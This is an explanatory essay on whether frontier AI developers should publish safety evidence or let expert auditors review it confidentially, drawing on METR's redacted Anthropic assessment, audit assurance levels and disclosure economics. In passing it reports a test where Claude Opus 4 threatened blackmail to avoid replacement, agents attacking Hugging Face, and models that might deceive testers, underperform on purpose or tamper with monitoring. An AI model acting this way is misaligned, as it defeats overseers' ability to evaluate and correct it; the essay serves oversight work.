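# Publishing frontier AI safety evidence or delegating its review to expert auditors

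## Publication, expert audit and commercial secrecy

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact the report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

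Companies that build AI systems hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those systems are. Outsiders who want to hold them to account can press them to publish it, so that anyone can check it, or let a trusted expert body examine it in confidence and report a conclusion. Confidential review has gained ground quickly. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The document also signalled that there would be no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It is much less clear whether such reviews can replace publication.

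### Safety evidence and its holders

Safety evidence means test results, incident records, data from training and monitoring, and the reasoning a developer uses to judge a system's risk. In a typical test, evaluators give a model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking or biology, while others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that an auditor may also want the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), transcripts of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and incident reports. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with only documents, even a million of them, can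 make no progress because the work depends on talking to staff.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw in its work at Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). The list includes unreleased models' scores on internal tests, the computing power used for training, historical data on how efficiently the company trains its models, staff surveys on how much AI speeds up each team, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic redacted the detailed version of this list, and in a few cases it withheld relevant information from METR altogether as too sensitive.

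The developer holds nearly all the information. A private evaluator such as METR sees what the developer agrees to show. Government evaluators are public bodies that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office. The public has the documents that companies choose to release and whatever people can learn by using the products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on these public materials, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

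Unpublished evidence can change a conclusion as well as make it more precise. According to thezvi, a reader with only the public record could still believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. But results from the company's unreleased models contradict this.

Most of the safety evidence that developers publish appears in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards; Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ran to 120 pages. A risk report is a periodic argument that the risk from a developer's systems is acceptable. It often has a private version and a shorter public one, which is produced by redaction, the removal of information before publication. Evaluators' reports are also redacted, usually at the request of the company under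 review.

Some evaluators add a redaction statement to their reports, a public note on whether anything was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from gaps noted in the text. The November 2026 statement is of the same type, but it reports that material important to the conclusions was redacted.

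### From full release to a bare verdict

Public disclosure here means releasing safety evidence to anyone, in enough detail that others can check or reinterpret it. A press release announcing that a model passed its tests does not meet this definition. In a delegated expert audit, an expert body reviews unpublished evidence and reports its conclusion to people who cannot see it. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to verify companies' safety and security claims and to measure their practices against relevant standards. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

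Most real reviews fall somewhere between these two. Full release would mean publishing everything an evaluator relied on, and even the keenest advocates of openness stop short of that. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for a norm she calls evidence transparency, under which evaluators publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. She concedes that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they could form their own view on the hard questions of interpretation. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra believes that a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident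 about as well as she can.

Release with redactions is the next step down. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 was released this way, and a reviewer with access to the fuller version can make checks that the public could not make alone. When METR reviewed the company's pilot risk report in 2025, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented publicly on what Anthropic had cut.

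Further down, an evaluator publishes a summary of its findings with a redaction statement. METR's November assessment comes close to this. METR submitted a version of about 100 pages to Anthropic, and the public text includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Even a candid statement has limits, since METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

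In a bare verdict, the evaluator announces whether the risk is acceptable but leaves out the supporting material. Cotra's main complaint about this format is that outsiders cannot tell a thorough investigation from a careless one.

The last arrangement sends the report to government only. Officials may learn a great deal, but the public learns nothing. This arrangement is easy to combine with the others. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose giving outsiders a summarised or redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Access to a report can also change after its release. Once METR's November report was out, thezvi urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version.

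These arrangements differ in how much is published and in who decides what is published. Who decides depends on the contracts between evaluators and developers. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish may release a long and detailed report, but only when the developer is content with it.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies keep safety evidence back for at least three reasons, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

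Trade secrets are the reason developers most readily cite for not publishing safety evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies described this overlap as a key sticking point. The November assessment shows why, because anyone who asks whether AI is speeding up AI research needs to know how quickly a developer's training methods are improving and what is driving the improvement, and competitors would like the same information.

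A second reason is that the details themselves can be dangerous. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in Transformer, argues for openness using the hypothetical case of a company that discovers its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon. It says biosecurity experts and officials should be told immediately. But publishing the route itself would also reveal it to the people those experts fear. In this case a confidential channel serves the public better than publication, provided that someone competent receives the information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has begun to play this role at Anthropic by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

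Companies may also want to withhold safety evidence to avoid embarrassment or legal liability, though they seldom give this as a reason. The system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional company, where the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair when it was about to be replaced. This led to headlines about blackmail. Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* praised the disclosure but warned that the backlash could teach other developers to reveal less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reserved the right to redact legally privileged, proprietary and security-sensitive information from evaluators' reports, but has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she still expects politics and commerce to settle such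 decisions.

In practice, developers mix commercial and safety reasons for withholding evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The safety reason may well be right, since a method that accelerates one company would presumably accelerate its rivals. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell how much of the redaction it justifies.

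These reasons justify different degrees of secrecy. Protecting a trade secret is a good reason to keep information from competitors, but a poor reason to keep it from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Trade secrets also usually lose their value with time, whereas hazardous details may need to stay permanently restricted to a few qualified people. From the public's point of view, embarrassment does not justify secrecy, but it gives companies a strong incentive to describe awkward facts as trade secrets or hazards.

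### Five jobs for disclosure

People who call for disclosure want several different things from it, and an arrangement that delivers one may fail at another.

Both expert review and publication can help catch false or misleading claims. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall acceleration above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible on its face, but the news outlet KSL quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates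 the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only a reader with both versions could have caught this, which is an argument for expert access. Published detail also helps catch errors. Transformer reports that an independent analyst read the biological-risk tests OpenAI had released for its model o1-preview and concluded that they could not show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

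Disclosure also has to inform decisions. Users, insurers, investors and governments must decide whether to rely on a system or restrict it, and many of them would find a sound conclusion more useful than extensive data. That conclusion must arrive in time and keep its qualifications. In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on safety tests, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it had run any. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but holds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A one-word verdict would have omitted this second finding, which a government planning for the following year needs more than the first.

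Outside scientists need evidence to build on, and an auditor's verdict doesn't give them any. Researchers at one AI company learn how others train and monitor their models mainly from public documents, Cotra writes, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. To test another company's safety method on their own systems, they need more detail than those documents now give. Scientists outside the industry need it too, and she expects them to weigh safety against speed differently, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from haste. Ambiguous evidence benefits most from a wider readership, and the November assessment suggests that redaction withholds evidence of this kind. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were confident how to put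 it together.

Somebody also has to expose bad auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, Reuters notes, and an evaluator that works among a company's staff may come to like them too much. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL reports that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. If evaluators must publish their evidence and methods, other experts can tell the competent ones from those that are merely friendly to the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend another remedy, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could inspect confidential files itself, but the public would then have to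 trust it.

Disclosure can deter bad conduct. A developer that expects outsiders to discover a skipped test or a broken promise has a reason to run the test and keep the promise, whether or not anyone reads the report. The prospect of a confidential report to a regulator could have the same effect if the regulator had the power to act on it. But openness can also deter candor. When a frank system card brings a week of alarming headlines and a rival's silence brings only mild criticism, companies learn to write less down, or to decide that a model needs no system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. Voluntary disclosure is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the developers with the most to hide can decline to take part.

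## What theory says about publishing evidence and delegating its review

Neither Cotra nor Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to assess themselves, and both want outside experts to see unpublished material. Three of Cotra's colleagues at METR are among the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Cotra wants the public to get as much of the evidence as possible once the experts have finished, while Brundage and colleagues think a trustworthy conclusion will often have to be enough. Economists have studied a more general version of this problem since the 1970s, and their models help show where each case is strong.

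### The case for publishing

Cotra argues that an auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false and there is a method to settle it. She finds neither condition met for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Companies' claims are too general to confirm or refute, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Developers do report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Even forecasts for the next few months are unreliable, because AI systems that do AI research might suddenly produce far more capable successors.

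She therefore thinks it is too early to make verification the main job of outside evaluators. They should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, devising varied tests and publishing what they find. In the long run she wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, and people cannot negotiate those without a common understanding of the present risk and how well current precautions work.

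Publication would not only expose weak evaluators but also give that picture to rival companies and to scientists outside the industry. Companies might instead exchange evidence privately, but she says people have tried this and found it very difficult, and outside scientists still wouldn't see the evidence.

The argument is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker in areas such as information security, where Brundage and colleagues point out that there are already established penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. A reader can learn something from their verdict without seeing how they broke in. Cotra's case should also weaken over time if researchers develop tests with known error rates.

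In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes generating facts, such as a model's score on a hacking test, from analysing evidence, such as judging that the known facts add up to low risk. To accept a reported fact, a reader has to trust only that the evaluator is not lying, but accepting "based on private facts, things look ok" also requires trusting the evaluator's judgment. Buck complains that the literature on auditing, including the paper by Brundage and colleagues, often conflates the two. Cotra's objection to delegation applies mainly to analysis.

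### The case for confidential review

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication cannot be enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They expect unpublished information to matter more as AI advances. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, and tests of public products would miss those systems. Developers may also publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people break them. As systems become more complex, their outputs will reveal less about how they work, and some models may deceive their testers or deliberately underperform.

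The paper also warns of "abstraction errors", where an accurate finding about one part of a company leads to a false conclusion about the whole. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. An engineer may relax a filter after the test, making the result out of date. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company may defend its public service well but protect its model weights poorly. An auditor who can look around the company may notice these problems, whereas someone reading even a detailed system card sees only the part of the company that the card covers.

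How much an auditor can notice depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
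| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to key systems' internals, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across teams | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the auditor's sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
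| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any area | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion unknown even to well-funded designers of the checks |

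Writing in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for all advanced AI. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Though very uncertain, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if investment began quickly. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they largely assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor. So the audits that were feasible when the paper came out could not reassure anyone who suspected a developer of bad faith.

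A stated level is more useful than a bare verdict because readers learn how thoroughly the auditor was able to investigate. Brundage and colleagues also ask for records good enough for a second auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the remaining problem a "transparency-security tradeoff". AVERI is a nonprofit he co-founded to make such audits effective and universal. One of its tools rates the quality of benchmarks, and an auditor could use it to vouch for a company's internal tests without revealing their content.

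### Why silence should count as bad news

Cotra and Brundage both assume that developers will not voluntarily tell the public enough, but in the simplest economic model of disclosure they would. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could profit by keeping quiet about a poor product. In his example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 and knows how many are in each. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the box has no label, they should conclude that it is empty.

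Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay 50. Sellers above 50 would then gain by disclosing, which would leave only the lower half silent, and buyers would pay silent sellers only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would disclose next, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain. Milgrom reached the same result in 1981. Dranove and Jin (2010) conclude in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that costly disclosure laws would be unnecessary if the model held.

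When this theory is applied to AI, quality is the safety of a system and price is whatever a developer gains from being trusted, such as sales or permission to operate. One assumption fits well, since developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do. But several others that Dranove and Jin list fit badly. The theory assumes that quality lies on a single scale, but a model may be hard to misuse for hacking and still be prone to deceive its users. It also assumes that buyers care about every improvement in quality, but many of the people an AI accident could harm are not customers and cannot withhold payment.

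Grossman's result also requires claims that outsiders can easily check. He contrasts the apples with a doctor who has made a real contribution to the study of ulcers. To explain it to a patient, the doctor might have to teach them four years of medicine. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify that. Both sides of the AI debate raise versions of this problem. Brundage and colleagues worry that the public lacks the expertise to assess safety evidence, and want a qualified person to examine the record on its behalf. Cotra complains that companies' safety claims resemble the doctor's unverifiable claim to be the best.

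When nobody can verify quality, Grossman's alternative is for sellers to offer a warranty against something everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would take anything less than full coverage as an attempt to mislead them, so even a seller of bad cars has to offer it. Buyers therefore can't infer quality from the warranty, but the seller compensates them if the car fails. This could work for ordinary AI failures, such as deleted files. It works poorly for catastrophes, because a developer's promise to pay is worth little if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

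Unravelling also depends on readers marking companies down for not disclosing, which Buck describes as difficult in practice. AI Lab Watch, which scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the scores less credible. But if a rater replaces missing information with a best guess, a company doing worse than the rater would guess benefits from not disclosing. Brundage and colleagues favour marking a company down for missing information when it refuses an auditor access without adequate justification, and cite financial auditing standards as precedent.

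When some companies have innocent reasons for silence, a rater has to choose between an accurate score and one that rewards openness. This dilemma doesn't arise in Grossman's model because only the worst sellers stay silent, so the harshest assumption about them is also accurate.

### When silence pays

Cost is the most obvious innocent reason for not disclosing. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 showed that if disclosure costs something, only sellers above a certain quality will disclose. On the scale from 0 to 100, call this threshold t and the cost of disclosure c. Silent sellers are spread evenly between 0 and t, so buyers pay them t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold earns t − c by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. That seller must be indifferent between the two, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

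If disclosure costs 20, every seller below 40 stays silent, and buyers value them all at 20 because they cannot tell a respectable 39 from a dangerous 2. If it costs 50, the threshold reaches 100 and every seller stays silent. Even a seller at 100 would keep only 50 after disclosing, which is what buyers pay for a product they know nothing about.

For an AI developer, c is mostly the value of the published information to competitors. The best economic argument for delegated audit is that a company loses much less by showing its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement than by publishing them. If that lowered c from 20 to 5, the threshold would fall from 40 to 10, and many middling developers would submit to review. The gain is real only if the public believes the auditor as readily as it would believe the published evidence.

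Delaying disclosure may bring a similar gain. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu notes that the competitive cost of disclosure could fall over time and lower the disclosure threshold, which might explain why firms with bad figures report late. A rule that let AI companies publish training data after a delay would use the same effect, but the evidence might come too late for decisions about a new model.

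The model assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same for every firm, which is doubtful for AI. A leading developer may have the methods most worth copying, so a company with excellent safety work could have more reason to stay silent than a mediocre rival. Silence would then be weaker evidence of poor quality. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's later finding that the disclosure threshold falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. If Cotra is right about the science, most evidence on loss of control is imprecise, and a developer can withhold it with little damage to itself.

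Outsiders may also not know what evidence exists. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why managers withhold information even when it has no competitive value. One answer is that some managers really have nothing to report and cannot prove it, and those with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that a quarter of developers have run no safety test, and that disclosure is free for the rest. On the scale from 0 to 100, tested developers below 33 will then stay silent. The silent group consists of the untested quarter, whose average quality is 50, and an equal number of tested developers, whose average is about 17. The average for the whole group is 33, so no tested developer below that figure gains by speaking. (In general, if a share u has no evidence, the threshold is 100√u/(1 + √u).)

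This model fits AI closely. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety results, outsiders could not tell whether it had run the tests. A fairly easy remedy is to require developers to publish a list of the tests they have run, even without the results, so that the public can see who is withholding something. In the model, reducing the share of developers who might plausibly have no evidence from 25% to 1% lowers the threshold from 33 to 9.

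However, a duty to publish results can lead developers to test less if they can choose what to test. Dranove and Jin describe models by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which firms respond to mandatory disclosure by collecting less information. A drug company that must reveal every study of side effects may run fewer of them. An AI company could likewise avoid testing for dangerous capabilities, so a disclosure law would need to require those tests as well.

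Competition may also fail to expose a risk that a whole industry shares. Dranove and Jin give the example of a maker of slightly less harmful cigarettes, which would still rather not publicise the long-term harm because the news would hurt demand for every brand. An AI company with a better method of controlling deceptive models may hesitate to advertise it for the same reason, since it would have to explain that its models can deceive people.

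In Jovanovic's model, if sellers stay silent only because disclosure is costly, forcing them all to disclose does more harm than good. But the model includes only sellers and buyers. When a training method leaks, competitors gain much of what its owner loses, so society may lose less than the company does. Society could also lose more, if the leak speeds up a dangerous race. Exposing an unsafe system also benefits bystanders, whom the model leaves out.

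### What certifiers choose to reveal

A certifier's own interests can lead it to withhold information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that can test every product perfectly, charges sellers one fee and announces in advance what it will reveal. It earns the most by revealing almost nothing. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, and every seller that pays gets the same certificate. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst possible quality, so the certificate raises a seller's price from 0 to 50, and every seller will pay a fee of almost 50 to get it.

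If the certifier published exact scores instead, its fee would work like the disclosure cost in the earlier example. The most profitable fee would be 25, at which sellers below 50 would stay away and the certifier would earn an average of 12.5 per seller in the market. It prefers the uninformative certificate because low-scoring sellers will pay for that too.

The model describes a commercial audit industry better than it describes METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. Lizzeri also assumes that buyers expect the worst of anyone without a certificate, but customers use AI models that no outsider has audited. Even so, an evaluator that wants every company to take part has a similar reason to be vague. Buck notes that if reports make companies easy to compare, developers have more to lose by sharing confidential information. He says METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is deliberately very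 hard to use for such comparisons.

Competition between certifiers sometimes makes ratings more informative, as in work by Lizzeri and others that Dranove and Jin cite. But it also lets sellers shop around, which can bias the published results even if every certifier is honest.

Economists disagree about who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to stop depending on the companies they audit, and have called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Stahl and Strausz (2017) view payment by sellers more favourably. When sellers can buy a test, buyers count a missing certificate against them, and so learn something even about sellers that do not buy one. This is a good reason to make audits visible and expected, but an auditor paid by the seller may still soften its findings to keep a client.

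Wide participation in audits may matter more than their depth. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a certifier that maximises profit with a regulator that wants buyers to learn as much as possible. The certifier's best design leaves some sellers untested. This recreates Dye's problem because sellers with bad results can hide among the untested. The regulator prefers a less precise test that more sellers take. For AI, this favours a modest audit of every leading developer over a thorough audit of the two or three most willing, at least while audits are voluntary. However, a shallow audit that misses a catastrophic flaw is of little use, however many companies take it.

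Certification can also hurt good producers that go without it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that when some good products gain certificates, the average quality of the rest falls, which can drive out high-quality uncertified producers. A small AI developer that cannot afford the several hundred thousand dollars for an AAL-1 audit could be in this position.

### Collusion and capture

The certifiers discussed so far are selfish but truthful. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole considered a supervisor that can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A principal, such as a company's owner, hires the supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will offer the supervisor a share of the savings to stay silent. The supervisor then reports that it found nothing, and the principal cannot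 tell this report from that of an honest supervisor that found nothing.

The principal has two defences. It can reward the supervisor for bad news by at least as much as the agent would offer for silence, or it can reduce what the agent stands to lose. The first would be expensive in AI. If a damaging report would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, a $1 million fee would do little to offset what the developer could offer for silence. Favours other than money may also sway an evaluator, such as continued access or the hope of jobs for its staff at the company. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered free use of AI models to Brundage's institute, which does not intend to be an auditor.

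Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to government in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). A legislature relies on an agency to learn about a regulated firm, and the firm may try to win the agency over. They conclude that the legislature should lower the firm's stake in the agency's report, even if this reduces efficiency. They also find that an industry has more power over its regulator when the outcome it wants depends on the legislature's ignorance. For AI, the first result suggests graduated consequences, such as extra monitoring or a limited release, because a developer will fight hardest over a report that could lead to a ban on its product. The second is a reason to worry about reports that go only to government, because legislators who never see the evidence depend entirely on the agency.

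AI oversight is in some ways weaker than these models assume. In Tirole's model the principal hires the supervisor and sets its pay, but the public does neither for private AI evaluators, which also need the developer's consent to gain access. An AI auditor can also favour a developer without hiding anything, by reading ambiguous evidence generously, and that reading may be sincere. Publication makes this harder because other experts can read the same evidence and object.

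### The same verdict from two auditors

Suppose that 10% of AI systems are unsafe, and that a strict auditor and a lax one each pass 95% of safe systems. The strict auditor also passes 20% of unsafe systems, and the lax one passes 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system passed by the strict auditor is unsafe is (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95), or 2.3%. For a system passed by the lax auditor, 0.80 replaces 0.20 and the chance is 8.6%.

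| Out of 1,000 systems | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass (of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe systems that pass (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| All systems that pass | 875 | 935 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A pass from the lax auditor leaves almost four times as much risk as a pass from the strict one, but someone who sees only the word "pass" cannot tell which auditor gave it. If both auditors handle equal numbers of systems, that reader should put the risk at 5.5% either way. A government with only this information that accepts systems with less than a 5% chance of being unsafe would reject every system that passed, including those from the strict auditor, which meet its standard. The strict auditor gets no credit for its extra work, and a developer has no reason to prefer it.

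The public would probably struggle to learn from experience which auditor is strict. The two auditors' overall pass rates are 87.5% and 93.5%, so each would pass roughly nine of ten audits on average. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, and the worst failures may be so rare that a lax auditor is never held responsible for one. Even in busier markets, reputation does not reliably keep certifiers honest in the models that Dranove and Jin review. In one, certifiers report accurately until people trust them and then exploit that trust. In another, reputation keeps credit rating agencies honest only if much of their income comes from rating simple assets.

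Shopping for auditors can undo some of the benefit of strict auditing. Suppose a developer hires two strict auditors who make independent mistakes, and announces a pass if either gives one. An unsafe system has a 36% chance of at least one pass, up from 20% with one auditor. Among the systems that announce a pass, the unsafe share rises from 2.3% to 3.9%, although neither auditor has lowered its standards. A public register of every audit begun would remove the advantage of shopping.

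An overseer can also test the auditors. Dranove and Jin report that many American motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to the garages that inspect cars' emissions. This works because the department can tell whether a car should fail. Someone could similarly plant known flaws in an AI system to help estimate an auditor's error rate for flaws of that kind. For loss of control, there is not yet an agreed set of unsafe systems to use in such tests. The figures in the example are just as hard to obtain, because they require an agreed meaning of "safe" and knowledge of what share of systems are unsafe. Until those exist, readers can judge an auditor's strictness mainly from its methods and evidence.

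### When publication does harm

Publishing information can leave people worse off. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) shows that early news can destroy insurance. If one of ten shipowners will lose a ship worth 100 and nobody knows which, each can pay 10 into a common fund that will compensate the loser. Publishing the name of the doomed ship before they agree would not save it, but the other nine would refuse to join and its owner would bear the whole loss.

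Goldstein and Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) applies similar reasoning to bank regulation. Suppose three banks hold assets worth 6, 10 and 14, and each must raise 9 to survive. Only the regulator knows which bank is which. If it publishes nothing, investors will pay the average of 10 for each bank's assets, and all three survive. If it publishes the values, the weakest fails. In a crisis, when the assets are worth 2, 8 and 12, the average is about 7.3, so all three would fail if the regulator published nothing. Full disclosure would save only the strongest. The regulator can save two banks by identifying only the weakest, because investors will then pay an average of 10 for the assets of each of the others.

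Both results hold only if people can do nothing useful with the news except refuse to share a loss. AI safety evidence has other uses. A developer can repair or withdraw an unsafe system, and customers can stop relying on it. If investors desert a reckless developer, that may also be a benefit. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make more insurance available. They report that some insurers exclude harms from AI because they understand the risks so poorly.

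The banking model applies better to a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. If an evaluator announces that one company's safeguards against weapons questions fail, attackers will know which company to target, so a short delay or a less specific warning may be wise. This kind of harm comes from specific details, such as a working attack or a training method that rivals could copy. An evaluator can usually withhold those details and still publish which tests it ran, how it ran them and how much its conclusion depends on what it left out.

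## Field and natural experiments on auditors and published ratings

In theory, auditors will be tempted to go easy on a company that picks and pays them, and published results will change conduct only if someone acts on them. Economists have tested both ideas in studies of factories, village roads, mayors, restaurants, hospitals and banks. The most useful studies compare the auditor's report with an independent measurement of the same thing to count how often the auditor was wrong.

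### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private environmental audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Despite these rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

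Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives for two years. They placed a random half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

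The colleges also checked plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and most of the reported figures were just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying with the law.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

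The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

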